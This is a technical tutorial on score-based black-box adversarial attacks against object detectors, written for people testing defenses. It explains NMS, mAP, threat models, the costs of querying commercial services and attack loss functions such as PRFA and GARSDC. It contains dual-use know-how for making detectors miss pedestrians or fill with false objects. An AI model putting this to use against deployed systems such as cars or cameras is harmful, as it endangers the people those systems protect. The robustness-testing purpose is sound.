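# Score-based black-box attacks on object detectors, and how to use them to test defenses

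## What an object detector returns and what an attacker can see

An object detector finds the objects in an image and names them. It consists of a neural network followed by some ordinary code, and it returns a list. Each entry holds a rectangle around an object (the bounding box), a class label such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, security cameras and industrial inspection systems use detectors.

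An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the detector's output wrong. In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the network, but can send it an image and read the boxes and scores it returns. The attacker then alters the image slightly and sends it again, keeping the alterations that move the scores toward the attacker's goal. Each image sent, together with its output, is one query. People who build or audit detectors run these attacks to test whether a detector, or a defense added to it, resists them.

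### From a street photograph to a list

Given a 640-by-640-pixel photograph of a street with one pedestrian and one parked car, the YOLO26 detector outputs 8,400 candidate boxes by default, according to the current documentation from its developer, Ultralytics. Each box has four coordinates and one score per class. With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, the output contains 705,600 numbers. Nearly all of the candidates lie on road, wall or sky and have scores close to zero.

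A confidence threshold removes those. If the threshold is 0.25, every candidate whose best class score is below 0.25 goes. The survivors still include several boxes on the same pedestrian, each shifted a little from the others, so the detector needs a way to tell that two boxes are duplicates. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

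IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose box A on the pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and box C is the same size but 20 pixels further right and 20 lower. They share a region of 80 by 180 pixels, or 14,400 pixels. Each box covers 20,000, so together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 14,400 = 25,600. The IoU is 14,400 / 25,600, or about 0.56. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

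Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this number to clear out the duplicates. It sorts the boxes by score, keeps the highest, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, then moves to the highest box remaining and repeats. Most implementations do this separately for each class. With invented scores and an IoU limit of 0.5, the street photograph might go like this:

| Candidate | Class | Score | Result |
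|---|---|---|---|
| A | person | 0.92 | Stays, as the highest-scoring person |
| B | person | 0.85 | NMS deletes it (IoU with A: 0.82) |
| C | person | 0.60 | NMS deletes it (IoU with A: 0.56) |
| D | car | 0.88 | Stays, as the highest-scoring car |
| E | car | 0.71 | NMS deletes it (IoU with D: 0.75) |
| F | person (really a lamp post) | 0.12 | The confidence threshold removes it |

The final list has two rows, A and D, of six numbers each: four coordinates, a confidence and a class. Someone outside the system gets 12 numbers out of the original 705,600.

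The IoU limit is a compromise between two errors. At 0.6 instead of 0.5, box C would survive and the list would show a second pedestrian who does not exist. If the limit is too low, NMS can delete one of two people walking side by side if their boxes overlap enough. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) attributes the problem to using one fixed parameter for every scene, crowded or empty.

### Which detectors need NMS

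Detectors produce duplicate boxes mostly because of how they are trained. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *YOLOv10* that YOLO detectors usually learn from a one-to-many assignment, in which several candidates count as correct for the same object. This gives the network more to learn from, but also teaches it to produce several boxes per object.

Faster R-CNN, the best-known two-stage detector, applies NMS twice. Its first stage places nine reference boxes, or anchors, at each position of a coarse grid (Ren, He and colleagues, *Faster R-CNN*, 2015), which makes roughly 20,000 anchors for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. It gives each anchor an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7 then cuts the proposals to about 2,000. At test time, the best 300 or so go on to the second stage, which assigns classes and adjusts the boxes.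 A second round of NMS then removes duplicate detections.

One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which is faster. Most of them still need NMS at the end.

DETR does not need NMS to remove duplicate boxes. It uses a transformer, a type of network in which each element can exchange information with all the others, and it has a fixed number of output slots, 100 in the original version. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) matched each real object to exactly one slot and trained the remaining slots to output "no object", so a duplicate counted as an error. To check that this worked, they ran NMS on the output of each layer of the decoder, the part of the network that produces the boxes. NMS helped after the first layer, where duplicates were still common, but slightly lowered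 accuracy after the last layers because it deleted correct boxes.

You can no longer tell from the YOLO name whether a detector runs NMS. Wang and colleagues gave YOLOv10 a second output branch with one-to-one matching, so that it can run without NMS. YOLO26 has both branches. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the NMS-free branch the default, but according to the current documentation, prediction now runs NMS unless the user turns it off. Ultralytics reports that the NMS branch is 0.6 to 0.8 points more accurate. If a robustness test is reported only as being on "YOLO26", readers cannot tell which branch the attacker faced.

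### How mAP scores a detector

Those points are points of mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy measure for detectors. mAP is also based on IoU, here between a predicted box and the box a human annotator drew. In the PASCAL VOC challenge, an annual competition that ended in 2012, a detection counted as correct if this IoU exceeded 50%. If box A were the annotator's box, box C would pass a 50% threshold but fail a 75% one. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by the organisers Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, explains that duplicates were penalised, so five boxes on one object counted as one correct detection and four false ones.

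Average precision for one class is the area under its precision-recall curve. The curve comes from sorting all the detections of that class across the test images by confidence, then computing precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) after each one. The mean over all classes is mAP. COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 50% to 95%, so tighter boxes score higher.

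There is more than one way to compute that area. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva) works through an example with 24 detections and 15 real objects, in which two accepted methods of smoothing the curve give 26.84% and 24.56% for the same detections. PASCAL VOC changed methods in 2010. A two-point gap between two papers may therefore come only from how each computed the area.

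mAP can miss the effect of an attack because it depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. If an attack halved every score in the test set, mAP would stay the same, provided the evaluation applied no confidence threshold. But a deployed system with a threshold of 0.25 would lose every object that used to score between 0.25 and 0.5.

### Measuring the change to the image

Write x for the clean image and δ for the adversarial perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The detector receives x + δ. The attacker looks for a δ that makes the output wrong while its size stays within a limit ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. "Size" can mean several things, and the common choices are norms, which turn the whole perturbation into one number:

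- L0 is the number of pixels that change, however large the change.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value.

Color images have three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and researchers often scale these from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white then gives an L0 of 1, an L2 of about 1.7 and an L∞ of 1, the maximum. Shifting every value in the street photograph by 0.05 gives an L0 of 409,600 and an L2 of about 55, but an L∞ of only 0.05. The first change is a single speck, and the second may look like faint grain. Because an attack can be small under one norm and large under another, a budget needs to specify its norm.

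An L∞ budget of 0.05 corresponds to 12.75 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Files store whole numbers, so a strict implementation stops at 12. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, most of them use L2, L∞ or both. L0 suits attacks that alter only a few pixels, for example along an object's outline.

### Four kinds of access

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sorts attackers into four cases by what they know about the target. It covers image classifiers, which give one answer for the whole image, but the cases also apply to detectors.

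| Kind of access | What the attacker has | What the attacker sees of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The architecture, weights and gradients, and the details of any defense | Everything, including all candidates before NMS |
| Transfer | A surrogate model, and usually the training data to build it | Nothing, until the finished image goes in |
| Score-based | A limited number of queries | Boxes, labels and confidence scores |
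| Decision-based | A limited number of queries | Boxes and labels without scores |

The last two rows differ only in whether the attacker sees the scores. If a change to the image moves the pedestrian's score from 0.92 to 0.90, a score-based attacker knows to keep it. A decision-based attacker sees "person" both times and learns almost nothing until the label changes or the box disappears. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that decision-based attacks can take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

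The literature on detectors often uses the coarser labels white-box, grey-box and black-box, which don't reliably indicate what an attacker could read. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the black-box attacker may submit queries and read boxes and class confidences, which is score-based access in the table above. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights, but describes one attack, EBAD, as grey-box in one place and black-box in another.

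### Between scores and decisions

A score-based attack on a classifier usually gets a probability for every class, but a detector returns less. In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) assume the attacker receives only the boxes left after NMS, each with the score of its top class. They describe this as "an intermediate setting between score-based and decision-based settings".

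The system returns box A with the label "person" and a score of 0.92, but does not return the box's scores for the other 79 classes. An attacker who wants to change the label to "bicycle" therefore cannot tell whether the bicycle score is rising until it overtakes the person score.

Box B, which NMS deleted, can reappear. Suppose the attacker finds a change that lowers A's score to 0.10 but leaves B's score unchanged. A then no longer suppresses B, so the detector returns a person at 0.85, ten pixels to the right. The attacker sees only a small drop in the score, even though the change almost eliminated A. Liang and colleagues name this as one of the two main difficulties in attacking detectors by query. The other is the number of possible boxes, which grows with the square of the number of pixels. A 640 by 640 pixel image contains about 42 billion possible boxes. A YOLO detector scores only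 8,400 of them, but that is still far more than a classifier's single prediction.

The confidence threshold also hides low scores. An attacker trying to make the detector report a car on an empty stretch of road can't see the false car's score rise from 0.05 to 0.20 if the threshold is higher, because the detector returns no row in either case. Until the score reaches the threshold, the attacker learns only that the car wasn't reported, as in a decision-based attack.

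Such an attack is still score-based in the sense of the table, because each query returns a number that can change. But the amount of output varies between systems, so testers should report how much the attacker receives. By default, Ultralytics exports YOLO26 in a form that outputs all 8,400 raw candidates and requires the receiving software to run NMS. A tester who reads that output has much more information to guide an attack than a web service customer who gets two rows.

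### What the attacker wants

A wrong answer from a classifier is a wrong class. Detectors can fail in more ways, and Winter and colleagues sort attacks by the outcome:

- Vanishing: the pedestrian drops off the list.
- Mislabeling: the box stays, but the car becomes a "boat". In a targeted attack the attacker picks the new label in advance.
- Fabrication: the list gains objects that are not in the scene.
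- Latency: the detector takes longer to answer, which can be enough to disable a system that works in real time.

Some attacks succeed if they cause any error, and a few only shift the boxes. Nguyen and colleagues classify latency attacks as attacks on availability and the others as attacks on integrity, meaning the correctness of the output.

Fabrication and latency attacks often exploit non-maximum suppression (NMS). Daedalus shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap. Their IoU falls to 0, so NMS deletes none of them and the list fills with false objects. PhantomSponges adds so many non-existent objects that NMS itself slows down. DETR has 100 slots and no NMS, so it can't be attacked in this way. NMS makes vanishing attacks harder because the attacker has to lower the scores of the overlapping boxes that NMS would have deleted, as well as the score of the box it keeps.

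An attacker can also pursue any of these goals physically, by printing a patch or pattern and putting it on a sign, a car or a T-shirt. The design then has to work despite changes in lighting, distance and camera angle, and despite the printer's limited colors. The following sections cover only digital attacks, in which the attacker edits the pixel values of an image before it reaches the detector.

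## Deciding whether a score-based attack is the right test

A good reason to test a detector with a score-based attack is that the attacker you are worried about would receive scores. This is a better reason than the common claim that score-based attacks are the dominant kind of black-box attack. Published counts support that claim only among attacks that send queries, and almost all of the counting concerns image classifiers.

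### How common score-based attacks are

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a public collection of code for 59 attacks on image classifiers, of which 30 are transfer attacks and 29 send queries. The project's website, SCLBD's *BlackboxBench*, run by a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, divides the 29 into 16 score-based and 13 decision-based attacks. Score-based attacks are therefore a narrow majority of the attacks that send queries, but only 27% of the collection. An earlier edition, SRIBD's *BlackboxBench*, had 7 score-based and 8 decision-based attacks, so the majority depends on which attacks the curators had added by then.

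Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report a similar pattern in a broader survey, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They searched the main security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2014 on, followed up the citations, and found 164 black-box attacks on classifiers. Of the entries in their classification, 83 send no queries, 51 use scores and 30 use only labels. A few attacks appear more than once.

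*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) labels 14 classical black-box attacks as score-based, 10 as decision-based and 8 as transfer attacks. But four of the 14 are image corruptions such as fog and blur, or computer-generated noise textures, which can work without using any scores. Excluding those four leaves 10 score-based attacks, the same as the number of decision-based attacks.

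| Collection | Score-based | Decision-based | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRIBD (earlier BlackboxBench) | 7 | 8 | Not listed |
| SCLBD (BlackboxBench) | 16 | 13 | 30 |
| Suya and colleagues | 51 | 30 | 83 |
| Yan and Yin | 14 | 10 | 8 |

There is less evidence for detectors, and it doesn't show that score-based attacks dominate. The systematic review *Understanding Black-Box Attacks Against Object Detectors from a User's Perspective* (2022) found 29 black-box attacks on detectors. It examined what each attacker needs to know, what the attack does, how widely it applies and how to mitigate it. More than half of the attacks were "highly generalizable", and more than half of the recent ones had not been tested against any mitigation.

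In some papers on detectors, "black-box" does not mean that the attacker queries the model. Yahn (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, uses the term as a synonym for attacks built on a surrogate model. Most of the research reviewed in *A Robust and Secure Edge-Based AI System Against Adversarial Attacks*, a thesis on detectors in unmanned military systems, was digital and white-box. So if a paper reports that a detector resists black-box attacks, it is worth checking whether the attacker queried the detector.

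### Why researchers use scores

Scores let the attacker see progress before the attack succeeds. Zheng and colleagues describe the two kinds of query attack as starting on opposite sides of the decision boundary, the line between one answer and another. A score-based attack starts from the clean image and tries to cross the boundary without exceeding the perturbation budget. A decision-based attack starts from an image that already gets the wrong answer and tries to bring it closer to the clean one without losing the error.

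In the street photograph, the score-based attacker can keep each small change that lowers the pedestrian's score. The decision-based attacker first needs a version in which the detector misses the pedestrian, such as one with heavy noise added, and then removes the noise gradually, checking after each step that the detector still misses the pedestrian. If the queries run out early, the score-based attacker has a faint change that doesn't yet hide the pedestrian. The decision-based attacker already has one that does, but it is still too visible.

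Label-only attacks can need far more queries than score-based ones. Suya and colleagues report that with 10,000 queries per image, the best label-only attack on a classifier succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that read all the scores succeeded almost every time.

It would be a mistake to carry that gap straight over to detectors, because a detector without scores still returns box coordinates.

 

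*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) presents BlackCAtt, which looks for small sets of pixels that are enough to cause a detection and alters them. Using only the position and label of each box, BlackCAtt produced attacks comparable to or better than those of other black-box methods. When it also had scores, it could direct an existing attack to those pixels. Combined with Square Attack, a score-based method that changes square blocks of the image, it cut the average L0 distance (apparently the share of pixels changed) from 0.987 to 0.072 at a similar success rate. Hiding the scores may therefore make an attack more visible without preventing it.

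A score-based attack can also work without a surrogate model or training data. Many of the untargeted attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed, which aim for any wrong class, succeed in under 100 queries without either. But the two strongest score-based attacks in BlackboxBench, MCG followed closely by PRGF, both use surrogate models for guidance. A tester who runs only Square Attack is therefore modeling an attacker with fewer resources than the best published attack uses.

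The last reason is convenience. On an open model, researchers can read every score and send millions of queries without paying for them. BlackboxBench runs its attacks through a shared pipeline, so they differ only in their core steps, and reports the success rate and the mean and median number of queries. Published results on detectors are harder to compare because, as Nguyen and colleagues found, studies differ in their detectors, datasets, metrics and query limits.

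### What else the attacker may have

Whether the attacker sees scores is only one part of the attacker's access. Suya and colleagues sort attacks by four things:

- Interactive queries: whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final image.
- Feedback: only the top label, the scores of the top k classes, or the scores of all classes.
- Quality of other data: whether the attacker's own data overlaps with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all.
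- Quantity of other data: whether there is enough of it to train a useful model.

They also note whether the attacker has pretrained models, since a public model can stand in for data the attacker never had.

These distinctions give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for 12 of them. One big gap, which they consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice, is an attacker with plenty of data that only resembles the target's, such as a large set of photographs from the internet. The other is top-k feedback, for which they found only one attack, although most commercial services return scores in that form.

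Top-k feedback matters for detectors because a typical detection comes with one score for one class (k = 1). The survey team tested how much that one score helps by adapting Square Attack to use it and running targeted attacks on a classifier, with up to 100,000 queries each. The adapted attack clearly beat the only earlier method designed for top-k scores, but SignFlip, a decision-based attack that ignores the score, did better than both over most of that query range.

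The result may not apply equally to every goal. The attacks in that experiment started from an image of the target class and kept that class as the top answer, so the one score available was the target's. An attacker who starts from the clean street photograph and wants to turn "person" into "bicycle" doesn't have the "bicycle" score to follow. In a vanishing attack, the attacker needs to lower a score that the detector already returns for the clean image, so that score is useful from the first query. For either goal, it makes sense to run a decision-based (label-only) attack alongside the score-based one. If the decision-based attack does better, the score-based result understates what the attacker could do.

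The same survey shows how an unequal comparison can make it look as if attacks have improved. The ODS-RGF attack used four surrogate models to choose its search directions, and its inventors compared it with Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They made adversarial images on the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images that had failed. They called this Hybrid-Square.

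| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. Most of Hybrid-Square's images probably transferred at once. If each remaining image took the usual 2,317 queries, only about 5% of the images needed a search. A detector that takes many queries to attack from scratch may take far fewer for someone who has downloaded a similar detector.

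There is some evidence that transfer attacks on detectors can succeed without any feedback. *Zero Query Transfer Attacks* (Cai, 2022) found that, on COCO images, an attack that sends no queries did better than one that makes up to three attempts and learns from the first two.

Transfer attacks must run for enough steps to be a fair test. Researchers often stop targeted ones after 40 steps on the surrogate. When Suya and colleagues ran one of these attacks, MIDI-FGSM, for longer, its success rate on the target model rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The images fooled the surrogate almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped then would have missed most of the gain.

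### What commercial services return

Commercial image services often return scores, but rarely for every class. Google's Cloud Vision service uses tens of thousands of labels, and Suya and colleagues doubt that ordinary customers would want a score for each. They report that Clarifai, another provider, returns scores for at most 200 classes.

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, cite the object detection services of Clarifai and api4ai as examples of systems that disclose top-k scores. The target in their experiments, however, was a ResNet152V2 image classifier standing in for a remote one, not either of those services or any other detector. The attacks tried to make it label pictures of cats as dogs. They compared three established score-based attacks with their own, ECLIPSE, which estimates how individual pixels affect the score, blurs that estimate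 across neighboring pixels and uses a surrogate model to guide its search.

The team tested what happens to adversarial images outside the laboratory. They compressed the images as JPEG files, trained a program to tell them from clean ones, and asked 127 people how altered they looked. The AUC measures how well the program separated the two kinds of image, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The L∞ budget was 0.05 for the images in the survey and 0.1 for the rest.

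| Attack | Lost under 0.3 confidence after JPEG | Lost under 0.05 | AUC of the detection program | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89% | 19% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Square Attack | 27% | 15% | 0.96 | 9% |
| SimBA | 4% | 2% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 5% | 1% | 0.73 | 82% |

Panebianco and colleagues describe the first column as adversarial success, which seems too generous. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the "dog" score passes 0.5, and compression then lowered the score by a median of 0.15. With that drop, an image that stopped at 0.52 would end up at 0.37, and "dog" might no longer be the top answer. By the stricter measure in the second column, ECLIPSE was only slightly ahead of Square Attack, and it needed a median of 8,125 queries per image.

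A local test of a detector should apply JPEG compression at the same point as the real system does. If a service compresses each image on arrival, the attack can adapt to the compression because the scores already reflect it. If compression happens only after the attack has finished, such as when someone posts the image on a website, much of the perturbation may disappear.

In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a latency attack on commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Latency attacks fill images with false objects.

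The services don't return low-scoring boxes, so the team started with objects the detector would recognize. They collected pictures of objects from public datasets, pasted them into the target image on a grid, and counted how many boxes came back for each cell. They then gradually shrank the changes toward the perturbation budget, replacing any patch that stopped producing a box. Although the service returned scores, this is close to a decision-based attack because it starts with a successful attack and works back toward the clean image. They report successful attacks on Google's service at an average cost of under $1 each.

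Services can also round their scores. If a service reports two decimals, 0.917 and 0.923 both appear as 0.92, so an attack that improves the score by 0.002 at each step will often get the same number back. Providers can change all of these settings, so a tester should read the current documentation and then send a few images to check that the service matches it.

### What 4,000 queries cost

Providers usually charge by the image. At an illustrative price of $2 per 1,000 images, a budget of 4,000 queries would cost $8 per adversarial image. ECLIPSE's median of 8,125 queries would cost about $16, and Hybrid-Square's average of 117 would cost about 23 cents.

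Eight dollars won't deter someone who needs to get one image past a detector. Measuring a success rate costs more because it takes many images. Testing 100 would cost up to $800, and testing 1,000, the number BlackboxBench uses for ImageNet, would cost up to $8,000. On the tester's own machine, the four million queries for 1,000 images would take about 11 hours at 100 images a second and cost little more than the electricity. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from open models.

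Rate limits affect the attacker too. An attack that needs 4,000 queries takes 67 minutes at one query per second, but less than seven minutes at ten per second. A provider that watches for long runs of similar images may also block the account before the attack finishes.

### A cloud service, a car and a bought camera

A detector can face different attackers depending on where it runs. On a cloud service, anyone with an account can send images and read the boxes and scores. A score-based attack fits this case well, with a query budget based on the service's price per query and rate limit.

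A car's detector passes its results to other software, and someone at the roadside can't send it image files or read its scores. Yan and Yin note that many deployed systems show users only a final decision, and give intelligent vehicles as an example of where decision-based attacks apply. But those attacks still require querying the detector. An attacker who can't do that has to prepare everything in advance on a surrogate, so the better test is a transfer attack followed by physical tests. The manufacturer can still run a score-based attack on its own detector, but this tests the defense against an attacker with much more information than the one at the roadside.

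An attacker who has bought a security camera pays nothing per query, has no provider watching the queries and is in no hurry. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that keeps the weights secret. The attacker can still query the model without limit and may receive every score. A test budget of 4,000 queries would be too low to represent this attacker. Other cameras with the same software should make the same mistake on the same pixels, if the attacker can get those pixels into them.

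Someone who buys a car and finds a way to feed images to its detector is also in the position of the camera's owner, unlike a person at the roadside.

### Questions that fix the attacker's access

An evaluator can settle most of this before choosing an attack, by answering these questions about the system as it will be used:

1. Can the attacker send images and see the results before the real attack? If not, use transfer attacks.
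2. What comes back for each object? If it includes a score, run a score-based attack, with a decision-based one for comparison. If it includes only a box and a label, a score-based test assumes too much.
3. Which boxes does the system leave out? Write down the confidence threshold, the NMS setting and any limit on the number of boxes. A high threshold mainly hinders fabrication attacks.
4. How precise and how stable are the scores? Send the same image several times, then a version with a tiny change. This shows whether the service rounds its scores or adds noise to them.
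5. How many queries can the attacker afford? Work it out from the price, the speed limit and the time available. For a bought device, keep going until more queries stop producing more successes.
6. Which similar models and data can the attacker get? If the detector is a fine-tuned version of a public one, give the attacker the public one as a surrogate.
7. What happens to the image on the way to the detector? Resizing and compression belong in the test.
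8. Could the model change during the test? Chen and colleagues suggest sending identical images at different times and comparing the output. If it changes, results from before and after the change describe two different detectors.

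## Turning boxes and scores into a quantity to minimize

A score-based attack has to reduce the output of each query to one number, so that it can tell whether the latest change to the image helped. This number is the loss, or objective, and the attack tries to make it as small as possible. On an image classifier the usual choice is the margin loss:

margin = score of the true class − highest score of any other class

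Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat 0.80 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog", its next-best guess. The margin between the two scores is 0.65. If a small change to the image moves the scores to 0.70 and 0.22, the margin drops to 0.48 and the attack keeps the change. Once the margin is below zero, the classifier gives the wrong answer.

Attacks on detectors need a different loss from attacks on classifiers. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which adapted an attack on classifiers, attributes this to detectors' "richer output structure".

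### Why the margin does not carry over

The number of boxes changes from one query to the next, so the average score can rise even when an attack is making progress. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian at 0.92 and a distant cyclist at 0.40, for an average of 0.66. If a change makes the cyclist vanish and leaves the pedestrian's score alone, the average rises to 0.92, and an attacker minimizing the average would reject the change. An attacker minimizing the sum would keep it, because the sum falls from 1.32 to 0.92. EvoAttack, a genetic attack on detectors, uses an aggregate of the confidence scores, according to *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (2024). But a sum can rise when a change adds a false box, even if the same change lowers the pedestrian's score.

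The order of the boxes can also change between queries. The first box may be the pedestrian in one query and the car in the next, so the attacker has to match boxes to objects, usually by IoU with a reference box. For reference, researchers use the boxes that human annotators drew, but an attacker without annotations can use the detector's output for the clean image.

The third obstacle is NMS, which removes most of the candidates before the attacker sees them. White-box attackers can get around this by using the candidates from before NMS, but an attacker who receives only the final list can't. The 2018 attack took the highest "stop sign" probability over all grid cells and boxes, and pushed it below YOLOv2's default threshold of 25%. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) attacks a dense set of proposed boxes, because perturbing only some of them can fail when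 the detector may pick a new set in the next iteration.

### The PRFA objective

Liang and colleagues designed the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA), which tries rectangular changes at random positions, for an attacker with only that final list. It succeeds when no returned box has both the right label for a real object and an IoU of 0.5 or more with it. The loss adds up one term for every pair of a returned box and a real object. If s is the box's top score and r is the highest score among its other classes, the term is:

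- the IoU of the box and the object, if s is at least 0.90
- λ × (s − r), if s is below 0.90

When the detector is very confident, the attack therefore tries to move the box off the object. When confidence is below 0.90, it tries to change the label by narrowing the gap between the scores of the top class and the runner-up. The weight λ sets how much that gap counts relative to IoU. The paper's parameter settings don't include a value for λ, but the choice matters because the loss jumps at 0.90.

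A box with an IoU of 0.60, a score of 0.91 and a best rival at 0.03 adds 0.60 to the loss. If the score falls to 0.89, the second term applies instead, and with λ = 1 the box adds 0.86. The attack made progress, but the loss went up, so a search that accepts only steps that lower the loss would reject this one. With λ = 0.1 the box would add 0.086, and the same step would look like a large improvement. Anyone reimplementing PRFA should try several values of λ and report the one they used.

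The loss initially compares every box with every object. Liang and colleagues then restrict it to pairs of the same class, so "person" boxes are compared only with real people. With M objects, N boxes and |Y| classes, this cuts the number of comparisons from about M × N to about M × N / |Y|. For 20 objects and 100 boxes spread evenly over ten classes, the number falls from 2,000 to 200. The restriction saves nothing when everything belongs to one class, as in a photograph of a crowd. It reduces only the arithmetic after each query, not the number of queries.

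Because boxes are matched only to objects of the same class, a box whose label changes from "person" to "bicycle" no longer counts toward the pedestrian's terms, and it adds nothing to the total unless there is a real bicycle nearby. One box can still match several objects of the same class. If two people stand close together, the box on one also overlaps the other slightly and adds a second, smaller term.

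### If the service returns only the top score

The formula uses r, but the attacker Liang and colleagues describe receives only the top score for each box, so the attacker can't compute the second term as written.

If the target doesn't return rival classes' scores, an evaluator should minimize s alone instead of s − r. When the class scores add up to 1, r can't exceed 1 − s, so leaving it out causes an error of at most 0.15 when s is 0.85. The error can reach 0.50 when s is 0.50, where the label may be about to change. Many YOLO detectors score each class independently, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

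An evaluator who can read the rival scores on a local copy can use the original formula, but should state in the write-up which version produced the results.

### The box that reappears

In the street photograph, weakening box A brought back box B, which NMS had deleted. Such a swap can count as progress under the PRFA loss. Suppose box 1 has an IoU of 0.9 with the pedestrian and a score of 0.95, and box 2 has an IoU of 0.7 and a score of 0.92. Their IoU with each other must then be at least 0.6, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 returns only box 1.

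The attack now finds a change that lowers box 1's score to 0.85 and leaves box 2 unchanged. Box 2 has the higher score, so NMS keeps it and deletes box 1.

| | Score of box 1 | Score of box 2 | Box returned | PRFA loss | Highest score on the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.95 | 0.92 | Box 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| After | 0.85 | 0.92 | Box 2 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Both scores are above 0.90, so the PRFA loss is the IoU of the box the detector returns. The detector still reports a person at a score of 0.92, and the box still passes the 0.5 threshold, so the 0.20 drop in loss overstates the attack's progress.

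The step still has some value, because the new box fits less well. Of the ten IoU thresholds in COCO's mAP, box 1 passes nine and box 2 passes five. PRFA's results show a similar pattern. On Faster R-CNN, it cut mAP from 0.57 to 0.19 at an IoU threshold of 0.75, but only from 0.72 to 0.42 at 0.5. A looser box matters little, though, if the concern is that a car fails to notice a pedestrian.

One remedy is to attack each new box as it appears. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) does this against a 3D detector that combines camera images with laser distance measurements. The attack uses gradients but leaves NMS unchanged. It lowers the score of the highest-scoring visible box until the object is no longer detected or another box takes its place, then starts on the new one. It hid 94% of vehicles and 97% of pedestrians and cyclists. A score-based attacker has no gradients,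 so may need many more queries for each new box.

It also helps to choose a loss that stays high when one box for the object replaces another. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attacks aircraft detectors with small colored patches, using only the returned detections. For each aircraft, it takes the highest score among boxes of the right class whose IoU with the aircraft is at least a set threshold (0.3 in the experiments), or 0 if there are no such boxes. This needs no rival scores and no λ. In the example above, the value would fall only from 0.95 to 0.92, which fairly describes what happened to the detection but understates the progress on box 1.

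Minimizing the highest score is safer than minimizing the score of the box with the highest IoU. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) points out that the box with the highest IoU may have a low objectness score, in which case suppressing it achieves little.

### Raising false positives as well

A genetic attack called GARSDC deals with reappearing boxes by trying to fill their place. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, divide the returned boxes into true positives, which have the right class and an IoU above 0.5 with a real object, and false positives, which are all the rest. The attack weakens the first group and strengthens the second. Written with s and r as before, the quantity to minimize is:

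0.5 × (sum of s − r over the true positives) + 0.5 × (sum of r − s over the false positives)

The two weights are equal. Like PRFA's loss, this one needs the rival scores.

A false box can cause NMS to delete correct ones, because NMS has no information about which boxes are correct. Suppose all the boxes, including the pedestrian's true box, are the same height and 100 pixels wide, and differ only in horizontal position. Box 1 is 5 pixels to the right of the true box and box 2 is 18 pixels to the right, which gives roughly the IoUs of 0.9 and 0.7 used earlier. If the attack creates a third "person" box 34 pixels to the right of the true box with a score of 0.96, NMS keeps it and deletes the other two, whose IoUs with it are 0.55 and 0.72. The third box has an IoU of only 0.49 with the true box, so it counts as a false positive and the pedestrian counts as missed.

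But the false box has to be in the right position. If it is 40 pixels to the right, its IoU with box 1 is 0.48, which is below the NMS limit, so box 1 reappears in the output.

Liang, Li and colleagues measured the effect of the new objective by putting it into PRFA without changing the search. mAP under attack fell from 0.31 to 0.27 on the GFL detector and from 0.31 to 0.28 on YOLOX, while the average number of queries hardly changed. This gain was modest, and most of GARSDC's larger advantage over PRFA came from its search and from starting images generated with other models.

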